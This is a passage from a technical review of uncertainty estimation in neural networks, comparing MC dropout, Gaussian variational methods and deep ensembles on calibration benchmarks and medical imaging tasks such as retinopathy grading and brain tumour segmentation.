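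Variational dropout can still predict well, because the KL term is well behaved apart from the arbitrary constant. Hron and colleagues describe the method as penalised maximum likelihood, where the user may give the penalty any weight. But the method loses the Bayesian account of its uncertainty and of why it drives many weights to zero. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) restores this account with a proper two-level prior, which keeps the divergence finite.

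Kingma and colleagues also proposed a version in which all the weights leading out of a unit share one Gaussian multiplier, just as they share one mask in binary dropout. Each row of weights can then move only along a line through the origin. With a log-uniform prior on the weights, the KL divergence is infinite for the same reason as with point masses. Placing the prior on the multipliers instead avoids this, but leaves $\theta$ unpenalized, so the network may overfit. Continuous noise therefore doesn't by itself give a valid approximation to a posterior.

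### A separate Gaussian for every weight

A mean-field Gaussian with a Gaussian prior has neither defect. Bayes by Backprop, introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), is the standard way to train one. Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a second adjustable number $\rho$, which sets the standard deviation $\sigma = \log(1+e^{\rho})$ and keeps it positive. A training pass draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, uses the weight $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, and computes gradients for both $\mu$ and $\rho$. For a Gaussian prior with variance $1/l^2$, the KL term for one weight is

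$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(l^2\mu^2 + l^2\sigma^2 - 1 - \log(l^2\sigma^2)\Big).$$

It is smallest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1/l$, so the distribution of a weight that the data don't constrain returns to the prior. Standard dropout has no such term for the spread. In the one-weight example, this family contains the exact posterior, so the method finds it for any number of measurements.

Treating the weights as independent becomes a problem when there are many of them. Suppose the output is the sum of the weights of 100 identical units, with noise of variance 1 and a negligible prior. The data determine the sum of the weights but not how it divides among them. In the exact posterior after $N$ measurements, errors in the individual weights cancel, and the output has variance $1/N$. The best independent Gaussians each have variance $1/N$, but their errors don't cancel, so the output has variance $100/N$.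 After 10,000 measurements, they give a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.01, which is worse than the 0.062 of dropout with a learned rate. The mean-field spread at least shrinks at the right pace, whereas dropout's collapses to zero.

This example also suggests why wide mean-field networks are hard to train, since independent noise in many weights adds up and swamps the signal. Noise in the gradients is another difficulty. If a whole batch uses one draw of the weights, its examples share the same random error, which a larger batch doesn't average away. Drawing separate weights for each example would take a million random numbers per example in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The local reparameterization trick of Kingma and colleagues instead samples the total input to each unit, which takes only 1,000 random numbers per example. This total is a sum of independent Gaussians,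 so it is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance are easy to compute. Binary dropout largely avoids the problem because it already draws a separate mask for every example.

Large networks can still be a problem. Toure and Stephens trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The ordinary network was right 81.2% of the time and the mean-field one 75.2%. They raise the weight of the KL term gradually during training and also recommend adjusting it on validation data, so the method again has a setting chosen by hand, much like the drop rate.

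### Gaussians with correlations

A full covariance matrix for a million weights would have about half a trillion distinct entries. A rank-$r$ covariance, like those Le Folgoc and colleagues fitted to their ten-weight regression, is smaller but still takes $r+2$ numbers per weight. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights with $r = 15$, that is 17 million numbers.

Toure and Stephens instead restrict the weight matrix to a product $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with $r$ columns each. Every entry of $A$ and $B$ has its own independent Gaussian. The same layer then needs 60,000 numbers, compared with two million for a mean-field Gaussian. Two weights in the same row or column of $W$ share a row of $A$ or $B$, so their errors can be correlated. This includes weights that lead from different units into the same output, which standard dropout treats as independent. In the film-review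 test, this network reached 80.6%, close to the ordinary network's result.

A drawback of this restriction is that every sampled matrix has rank at most $r$, so the weights can vary in fewer directions. The mean-field approximation also still tends to understate variance within $A$ and $B$.

### Binary and Gaussian noise on the same regression

*Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, compares four approximating distributions on 5,000 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve. The distributions are binary dropout with a drop rate of 0.5, Gaussian dropout with the matching $\alpha$, a Gaussian for each weight, and the two-bump mixture from the dropout derivation, with the bump width learned instead of fixed near zero. The main networks have four hidden layers of 1,024 units.

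Binary and Gaussian dropout gave practically identical uncertainty. One would expect this from Wang and Manning's Gaussian approximation to dropout, because in layers of about a thousand units the size of the noise matters much more than its shape.

The distributions with learned widths did worse, even though their networks were trained for twice as many epochs as the dropout networks. Both seemed to underfit the data in the large networks, but not in networks with 128 units per layer. However, Gal gave all the weights in a layer the same standard deviation to save parameters, so this was a restricted form of mean-field inference. He also compared the methods using plots instead of scores.

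The same chapter reports tests by Thang Bui and colleagues on the ten regression data sets. The tests included two methods that sample from the posterior and need no variational family. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the training steps, beat dropout on five data sets and lost on the other five. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best on average. Both took much longer to run.

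Gaussians did better than dropout in a more recent comparison. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained small networks to reproduce a formula used to simulate turbulent flow. They had 80,000 training points without noise and knew the correct answer everywhere. A Gaussian process was the most accurate, followed by an ensemble of 40 networks, variational inference with a Gaussian prior, and MC dropout. Outside the range of the training data, the ensemble had the best log-likelihood in both tests.

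The drop rate in that study was only 0.1%. With two hidden layers of 20 units, about 96% of random passes leave every unit on, so dropout could represent little uncertainty. A higher rate would probably have made a network of this size less accurate. The result shows a practical weakness of dropout in small networks, but it doesn't show how well binary masks can represent uncertainty at a more typical rate.

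### Diabetic retinopathy

Toure and Stephens (2026) compared MC dropout with a Bayesian network and an ensemble in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They pooled 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Two of the four grades require treatment. The test set had 7,948 photographs.

All three methods used EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier, but placed the randomness in different parts of it:

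- The Bayesian network had Gaussians throughout. Most of its convolutions and its final layers used the low-rank form $AB^\top$, with independent Gaussians on the factors. Some small specialised layers had an independent Gaussian for every weight.
- The dropout network had a drop rate of 0.3 before the final layer and no randomness elsewhere.
- The ensemble had five networks that shared one partly trained starting point and then trained separately.

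The first two methods used 30 random passes per photograph. In the test, a doctor would examine the photographs with the highest uncertainty and the network would decide the rest. Toure and Stephens took the patients left to the network who needed treatment and calculated the fraction it classified as not needing any. The table gives this fraction (lower is better), averaged over every possible share of photographs left to the network.

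| Uncertainty measure | Bayesian network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | not reported |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Largest contribution from a serious grade | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Confusion between serious and mild grades | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

The last two measures are new. They start from an approximation that splits mutual information into a contribution from each class,

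$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{2\,\bar{p}_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ in a random pass and $\bar{p}_k$ is its average. The third row of the table uses the larger $C_k$ of the two serious grades. The fourth combines the contributions of serious and mild grades whose probabilities trade off against each other from pass to pass.

With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, dropout and the Bayesian network scored about the same. Dropout had the best score in the table, but that doesn't show that its uncertainty was better, because a more accurate network misses fewer patients even if its uncertainties are no more informative. The dropout network was more accurate; when each method kept the 80% of photographs with the lowest entropy, dropout classified 87% of them correctly and the Bayesian network 84%.

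Toure and Stephens emphasise that the best measure changed with the method. They attribute this to skewness in dropout's passes, which makes the approximation behind $C_k$ unreliable for rare classes. By their criterion, the approximation was reliable for the most serious grade in 22% of cases with dropout, 63% with the Bayesian network and 85% with the ensemble.

They blame the coarseness of dropout's samples, but a wider spread in the log of the probability could explain the difference in skewness without any point masses. When a class has a low probability, Gaussian noise in the raw outputs also skews the distribution of probabilities. If the log of the probability has a standard deviation of 0.43, their skewness ratio is about 0.22, the median they found for the Bayesian network on the most serious grade. A standard deviation of 0.8 gives about 1.16, close to dropout's median of 1.13.

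### The same network with three different last stages

The retinopathy study changed the distribution, the layers that used it and the network's accuracy all at once. Another experiment by Toure and Stephens is closer to a controlled comparison. They froze a trained image network and added a final classifier that was either low-rank Gaussian, mean-field Gaussian or an MC dropout network with a drop rate of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information was 0.039 for both dropout and mean-field, and 0.0045 for low-rank. Restricting the rank changed the mutual information far more than replacing Gaussians with masks did.

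They then replaced some training labels with random ones and measured the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives the size of this ratio, using mutual information. CIFAR-100 is a similar data set with 100 classes.

| Data set and share of random labels | Low-rank | Mean-field | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
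| CIFAR-10, 50% | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The mean-field Gaussian had a lower ratio than dropout in all four cases. The low-rank Gaussian was worst on CIFAR-10 but about level with the mean-field Gaussian on CIFAR-100. The order changed again when Toure and Stephens trained whole networks from scratch on pictures of clothing. The low-rank network's ratio averaged below 0.01, while the mean-field and dropout networks were both near 0.1.

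They treat zero as the ideal, which is debatable because noisier labels carry less information about the weights, so the exact posterior should widen too. The experiment shows that the families respond differently to noise, but without a reference such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo it can't show which response is correct.

### Ensembles of separate solutions

None of these Gaussian families deals with the third cause in the table of failures, because each is centred on a single setting of the weights. A deep ensemble covers several regions of weight space more simply. It averages the predictions of $M$ networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and uses their disagreement as the epistemic uncertainty. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues established the method in 2017, and usually used about five networks.

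Training several networks from different starts works because the training loss has many minima, and a different start can lead to a different one. Grogan and colleagues point out that some of these minima represent the same function, for example with two hidden units swapped. Different weights help only when the functions differ too. Networks that fit the same data must make nearly the same predictions there but can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement tends to grow where data are scarce.

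In an ensemble of dropout networks, the two kinds of variation add:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a network} + \text{variance between the networks' means}.$$

Suppose dropout gives each network a standard deviation of 0.1 at every input. Where the networks agree, the total standard deviation stays at 0.1. In a gap where their average predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the total rises to 0.51. This is how pooling improved the flat intervals that Djupskås and colleagues found.

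Ensembles can also fail. In the one-weight example there is only one minimum, so every network reaches the same weight and the ensemble shows no uncertainty, even after a single measurement. Osband and colleagues used resampled data and fixed random networks to try to supply the missing variation. Five networks also give only a rough estimate of spread. If their predictions vary like Gaussian draws, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third.

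### What each method costs

The table compares costs for a network with $P$ weights, $T$ random passes per prediction and $M$ networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Numbers to store | Training runs | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | $P$ | 1 | $T$ |
| Mean-field Gaussian | $2P$ | 1 | $T$ |
| Low-rank factors | $2r(m+n)$ per $m \times n$ layer | 1 | $T$ |
| Deep ensemble | $MP$ | $M$ | $M$ |
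| Ensemble of dropout networks | $MP$ | $M$ | $MT$ |

An ensemble of five networks takes a lot of compute to train but can need less per prediction than the random methods, because it makes five passes where they often make 30 or 50. Five dropout networks with 50 passes each need 250 passes per prediction.

Toure and Stephens measured some of these costs on the film-review transformer, though not for dropout. The ordinary network had 9.9 million parameters.

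| Method | Parameters | Peak memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank factors | 1.5 million | 358 MB | 8 minutes |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 19.8 million | 721 MB | 23 minutes |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 670 MB | 65 minutes |

How much training time the low-rank network saved depended on its size. The smaller versions used much less storage but trained hardly any faster. Even on the transformer, part of the time saved came from needing fewer epochs. In a benchmark with matched steps, an epoch took 5.9 seconds with low-rank factors, 6.5 with mean-field Gaussians and 19 with the ensemble.

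## How well calibrated are dropout's uncertainties on standard tests?

A method is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the 2015 appendix that contains their derivation, Gal and Ghahramani warned that a dropout model isn't calibrated, because it takes its properties from the Gaussian process it approximates, which isn't calibrated either. The size of a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its covariance function, which in a dropout network depends on the nonlinearity and the prior over the weights. The uncertainty can therefore grow with the magnitude of the data or differ in scale between data sets.

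They suggest two adjustments for regression. One rescales the uncertainty linearly to remove the effect of the data's magnitude. The other replaces each standard deviation with its percentile among those on the training inputs. A standard deviation of 5 then counts as high if the standard deviations for nearly all other points are between 0.2 and 2, but as low if most are between 10 and 15.

Percentiles make models comparable, but they only rank the inputs, so an input in the lowest percentile can still have an interval that is far too narrow. The warning is stronger than the argument supports. If the data came from the assumed Gaussian process, that process's exact posterior would be calibrated on average. The argument therefore shows that calibration depends on the prior, not that it always fails. Dropout adds its own approximation error, and the combined error can be measured only by testing.

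### Calibration error, coverage and the Brier score

The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the model gives to the class it chooses. To compute the ECE, one sorts $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_S$ by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big| .$$

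Here is an example with 100 predictions and two bins.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.08$. If we put all predictions into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE falls to 0.04. The model is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, so merging them partly cancels the errors. ECE values are therefore comparable only when the bins are the same.

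A model can also have a perfect ECE without being useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that this happens if a model ignores its input and always gives each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. With ten equally common classes, such a model gives each one a probability of 0.1 and is right 10% of the time.

The Brier score exposes this trick. For one prediction, it adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome:

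$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{c} (\bar{p}_c - y_c)^2 ,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0, for full confidence in the right class, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one. The model that always states 0.1 scores 0.90. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.14 when the first class is correct and 1.14 when the second is. (Some authors divide by the number of classes. Ovadia and colleagues do so in their formula, but the scores they report are too large for that, so they must be undivided sums.)

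The Brier score and the log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best average score by predicting the true probabilities. The average Brier score penalizes miscalibration and rewards resolution, which is how well the predictions separate inputs with different outcomes. A model can therefore become better calibrated and still score worse if it loses enough resolution.

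For regression, one checks calibration by measuring coverage, the fraction of test outcomes that fall inside a predictive interval. Coverage should match the interval's stated percentage. With a Gaussian predictive distribution, the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the 95% interval extends 1.96.

### What a good score can hide

Coverage tests the total uncertainty, which often consists mostly of noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the correct epistemic standard deviation is 0.1. If dropout gives 0.01, its epistemic uncertainty is ten times too small, but its 95% intervals still contain 94.9% of the outcomes. A user who relied on the epistemic part to choose new examples to label would be badly misled.

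Averaging over inputs can also hide errors. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. An interval of ±4.9 everywhere then covers 95% of outcomes overall, but practically all of them in the low-noise half and 90% in the high-noise half. Dropout's flat intervals, described earlier, could pass a coverage test in this way.

A model can be calibrated without a posterior over its weights. Temperature scaling keeps a trained network's weights fixed and divides its raw outputs by a single number chosen on held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that this gives well-calibrated predictions on ordinary test data.

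Where data are scarce, calibration can conflict with caution. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, explain this with a simple model of class frequencies. Suppose the only example seen belongs to class 1. The observed frequency of that class is 1, and this is the only estimate that is right on average over repeated samples of one example. It comes with zero uncertainty. Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives $2/3$, with a standard deviation of 0.24. That is more sensible after one observation, but it is biased towards one half and so not calibrated in the frequentist sense. With many examples the two estimates agree.

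### Ensembles on the regression benchmark

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which proposed deep ensembles as an uncertainty method, reported the first prominent comparison in which dropout did worse than ensembles. It used the ten regression data sets on which Gal and Ghahramani had tested dropout, with the same small networks. Each of the five networks in the ensemble predicts a noise variance for every input, whereas the dropout networks had assumed constant noise. The paper also reports results for a single network that predicts its own noise, which helps separate the effect of ensembling from that of predicting the noise. The table gives the log-likelihood (higher is better) for seven of the data sets.

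| Data set | MC dropout | One network, predicted noise | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.46 | −2.55 | −2.41 |
| Concrete strength | −3.04 | −3.22 | −3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | −1.99 | −1.61 | −1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | 3.80 | 5.65 | 5.63 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.79 |
| Protein structure | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.83 |

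The ensemble beat dropout on eight of the ten data sets, though on several of them by much less than the variation between training splits. Most of its large leads came from predicting the noise. On the naval data, a single network with predicted noise did as well as the ensemble. On the energy data, predicting the noise accounted for 0.38 of the ensemble's lead of 0.61. Kendall and Gal later showed that dropout networks can predict their own noise too, which means much of the gap comes from noise prediction rather than from using an ensemble instead of dropout masks.

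Dropout had a lower root mean squared error on eight of the ten data sets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest this is because their networks maximise the likelihood instead of minimising the squared error. Since dropout's predictions were usually more accurate, its lower likelihoods must come from its uncertainty estimates.

The ensemble comparison reused dropout's scores from the 2016 paper instead of running dropout again. With the longer training runs in that paper, dropout scored slightly better than the ensemble on Boston Housing and closed less than half the gap on the energy data. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal's results with equal training also suggest that the early comparisons understated dropout's performance.

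Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also measured coverage on the data set of songs and release years. Coverage was close to ideal for the ensemble with predicted noise. When they instead trained five networks on squared error alone and used only the spread of the predictions as the variance, the 80% intervals contained the true release year for only 20% of the test songs. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the stated standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. Computing intervals from the spread of dropout's random passes without adding the noise variance $1/\tau$ is the same mistake.

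### Digits, letters and house numbers

For classification, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran dropout themselves. On MNIST they used a network with three hidden layers of 200 units and a drop rate of 0.1, after finding that 0.5 did worse. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they used a convolutional network. An ensemble had better accuracy, log-likelihood and Brier score than dropout when the number of random passes equalled the number of networks in the ensemble. The two methods then need about the same amount of computation at prediction time, but the ensemble needs several times as much for training.

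The MNIST networks also received images of letters, for which no answer could be right. A good model should spread its probability over many digits. The ensemble's entropy on the letters rose much faster with more networks than dropout's did with more passes, and dropout remained almost certain about some letters. On a mix of letters and digits, dropout's accuracy was low even among its most confident predictions. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

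These tests use classes the network has never seen, so they show little about calibration on images that belong to a known class but look different from the training data.

### Calibration as the data shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested that case on a much larger scale. They trained residual networks, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, on clean images, then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They also tested predictions of clicks on online advertisements, using Criteo's data set of 37 million examples, and shifted the data by replacing some of the categorical inputs with random ones.

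On CIFAR-10, they applied dropout before every convolutional and dense layer, but not to the raw inputs. They also tried dropout before the last layer only. Both versions used 128 random passes on all three data sets, and the ensembles had ten networks. The table gives the median over the shifted test sets, and lower is better for both measures.

| | One network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Last-layer dropout | Ensemble |
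|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.416 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, Brier | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.667 |
| Criteo, ECE | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, Brier | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.366 |

Dropout had a much lower calibration error than a single ordinary network on both image data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it had the lowest median error of the five methods. This is the best evidence in dropout's favour, and strong evidence that the random passes improve the stated probabilities in large networks, where exact Bayesian methods are impractical.

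Dropout was less well calibrated than the ensemble where calibration was hardest. At the 75th percentile of ECE across the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, the ECE was 0.288 for a single network, 0.174 for dropout and 0.110 for the ensemble. At the 25th percentile, dropout was slightly better than the ensemble, at 0.021 against 0.031. Their ranking reversed in the same way on ImageNet. A comparison on clean or mildly corrupted images could therefore make dropout look as good as an ensemble.

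In Ovadia and colleagues' ImageNet tests, dropout's ECE was less than half that of the single network, but its Brier score was the worst in the table, and its log-likelihood was also worse than the single network's. These scores don't fully support their statement that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. Dropout probably made the network worse at telling the classes apart, which outweighed the better calibration. They tuned the drop rate on the other data sets but not on ImageNet, so a lower rate might have avoided some of this loss.

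On the advertising data, dropout was the best calibrated method. It also had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical inputs were random.

More weights alone don't explain the ensemble's lead on images, since doubling the number of filters in the single and dropout networks didn't improve their calibration under medium or strong corruption. But the ranking of the methods depended on the data set. A mean-field Gaussian did best on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, although it was hard to train on larger problems and performed very badly on the advertisements.

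In a text classification task, the ensemble again did best. Last-layer dropout made more confident mistakes than an ordinary network, especially on text from an unrelated source. That test used only five random passes.

### Street scenes and sampled posteriors

Similarly, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön found in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2020) that ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than dropout on two driving tasks, filling in incomplete distance measurements and labelling the pixels of street scenes. They trained the networks on synthetic images and tested them on real ones, which is a more natural shift than added blur.

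Ensembles' better scores don't show that they are closer to the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) sampled posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that the sampled posterior generalised surprisingly poorly to corrupted images. Ensembles did better on those images, although their predictions were fairly close to the sampled posterior's. So a method's score under shift, good or bad, doesn't show how well it approximates the posterior. The benchmarks measure whether the probabilities are useful on particular data, not whether dropout is good Bayesian inference.

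### A test with known probabilities

Benchmarks with real data can only compare a model's predicted probabilities with the frequencies in a finite test set. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this limit in August 2025 by using artificial data. Each example is a point in a plane, and its distance from the centre follows a different distribution in each of two classes, so the true probability of each class is known at every point. The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 74% of the time.

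The dropout network had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, a drop rate of 0.3 and 200 random passes. The study compared it with an ensemble of 20 networks, two other neural network methods, a Gaussian process and a mixture model that also estimates the density of the inputs. The training sets had between 250 and 10,000 points.

All six methods gave probabilities close to the true ones when training data were plentiful, and generally improved with more data. The calibration measures were noisy and often ranked the methods differently, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer an ensemble to dropout on familiar data.

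At distances many times larger than those in the training set, every neural network method became nearly certain. The dropout network gave one class a probability close to 1, with almost no variation between passes, and the ensemble did the same in nearly all cases. The Gaussian process instead gave a probability of about one half, with high uncertainty.

Grefsrud and colleagues attribute this to combining ReLU units with a softmax. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the difference between the raw outputs keeps growing. The spread of that difference over the random passes can grow in proportion, but it doesn't show in the softmax probabilities, as in the earlier two-class example. This is why ReLU units can give widening intervals in regression, as in the carbon dioxide test, but complete confidence in classification.

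In the sparse outer part of the test data, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly on one data set but were wrong on the other. The networks had no more evidence on the first data set. Their extrapolation happened to be right, which would have improved their calibration score.

Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off, made dropout's probabilities less extreme. They settled at around 0.8, but dropout's uncertainty didn't clearly rise away from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from a few simple data sets. They also chose their settings by performance on familiar data, which favours good calibration there. Even so, they found a failure that training several networks doesn't fix, which qualifies the earlier findings for ensembles.

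Other recent comparisons, such as the turbulence and retinal studies described earlier, don't agree on a single ranking.

### How much depends on the settings

Across these studies, dropout is usually better calibrated than a single network, as well calibrated as ensembles on familiar or mildly shifted data, and worse calibrated than ensembles on strongly corrupted images. Changing dropout's settings can affect the result as much as switching to another method.

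The drop rate matters less than one might expect if the aim is only to rank predictions from most to least certain. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained ten networks at each rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, and measured how well the uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. On MNIST, rates up to 0.7 made little difference, while on CIFAR-10 the separation began to worsen at about 0.4. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked well on all three datasets, and raising the rate to add randomness brought no benefit.

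Calibration could still be more sensitive to the drop rate than the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. If a higher rate doubles the spread at every input, the ranking stays the same but the intervals become wider. Verdoja and Kyrki's experiments showed that the rate changes the size of the spread in regression. For classifiers, Grefsrud and colleagues found little difference between rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, except in networks with a single layer of 20 units, where higher rates reduced accuracy and moved the probabilities further from the true ones.

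Dropout also improves an ordinary network's calibration more than its ranking of predictions. Weiss and Tonella compared dropout with the plain softmax score of the same trained networks and found that dropout was no better overall at picking out errors. Ovadia and colleagues found that dropout was much better calibrated than a single network. So dropout may mostly correct how confident the network is, without much changing which predictions it is most confident about.

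Placement had a larger effect than the drop rate in these tests. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using dropout only before the last layer left the median ECE slightly worse than using no dropout, while using it throughout the network cut the median ECE by almost three quarters. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout reduced ECE about half as much as full dropout did, but had a better Brier score than either full dropout or the single network. Last-layer dropout can't capture uncertainty about the features, which a corruption may have distorted, but dropout in every layer can make a large network less accurate.

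The number of random passes is the easiest setting to choose. Ovadia and colleagues saw diminishing returns after five passes on CIFAR-10, and Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 were enough for most measures. Grefsrud and colleagues got much the same results with 50, 200 and 500.

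## Do dropout's uncertainties point to the errors in practical use?

A common use of uncertainty is selective prediction, which accepts the model's confident predictions and sends the rest to a person to check. This requires a good ranking, in which wrong predictions tend to have higher uncertainty than right ones. Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, so a method can rank predictions well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

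### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions.

| Case | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.98 | yes |
| C | 0.97 | yes |
| D | 0.96 | no |
| E | 0.95 | no |

The ranking is perfect, because checking the two least confident predictions finds both errors. The calibration is very poor, because the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.60. A constant confidence of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated on these cases but wouldn't help find the errors.

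A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The table contains six pairs of an error and a correct prediction, and the error has the higher uncertainty in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. Giving every prediction the same value of 0.60 would result in an AUROC of 0.5, the same as ranking them at random.

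Only the ranking of cases by confidence matters if a clinic has time to check a fixed share of them. The confidence values themselves also matter if the clinic instead refers every case below 0.90, and with this classifier it would refer nobody.

### Brain tumours

Medical imaging is a major use of MC dropout. A segmentation network labels each pixel of a scan as tumour or healthy tissue, and repeating the prediction with random dropout produces a map of where those labels are uncertain.

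Saumya B (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, tested such maps on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, a fifth of them held out for testing. The study trained four U-Nets, a standard design for segmentation, each with different alterations to the images. All used a drop rate of 0.3 and 50 random passes. For each test image, the study correlated each pixel's variance across the passes with whether the network mislabelled that pixel. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation averaged between 0.30 and 0.38, and the rank (Spearman) correlation between 0.11 and 0.12.

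Saumya B calls these correlations weak and concludes that the variance is of limited use for finding errors. For the image as a whole, that is too harsh. When errors are rare, even a perfect ranking has a low rank correlation. If $e$ is the fraction of wrong pixels and few pixels have tied variances, then

$$\text{rank correlation} = (2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3e(1-e)} .$$

The reported precision, recall and share of tumour pixels imply that about 0.6% of pixels were misclassified. With so few errors, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error can be at most about 0.13, and the correlations in the study correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.92.

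The result at the tumour's edge is more damaging. Both correlations were between −0.01 and 0.05 along the predicted boundary, where errors are too common for their rarity to explain the low values. The average variance was 9 to 20 times higher at the boundary than over the whole image. The maps therefore showed that the boundary was difficult, but not which parts of it were wrong. Saumya B limits the finding to variance and suggests that entropy or mutual information might do better.

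Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, used both of those measures on three-dimensional brain tumour scans of 126 patients from the public BraTS21 collection. They ran 20 passes with a drop rate of 0.2 on SegResNet, an existing network in which they turned on dropout only at prediction time, and on UNet-Res, which they trained themselves with dropout. The Dice score in the table measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. The enhancing tumour is the part that shows up with a contrast agent, and doctors use it to judge whether treatment is working.

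| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of entropy for wrong voxels | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Average entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

By AUROC alone, UNet-Res and SegResNet were equally good at flagging their errors. But UNet-Res was much less accurate on the enhancing tumour, where its entropy was only a sixth of SegResNet's. Its entropy was as low for patients whose Dice score fell short by more than 0.4 as for patients with good results, whereas SegResNet's entropy rose with its error.

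The AUROC doesn't show this because it pools all voxels, and most of them are easy. In these scans, 98.5% of voxels had an average tumour probability below 0.05. A randomly chosen correct voxel is therefore nearly always background, and an error can outrank it with only a little uncertainty. There can also be many false alarms even when the AUROC is high. Suppose a scan has a million voxels, 1% of them wrong, and a threshold flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct voxels. That is 9,000 errors and 49,500 correct voxels, so only about 15% of the flagged voxels are errors.

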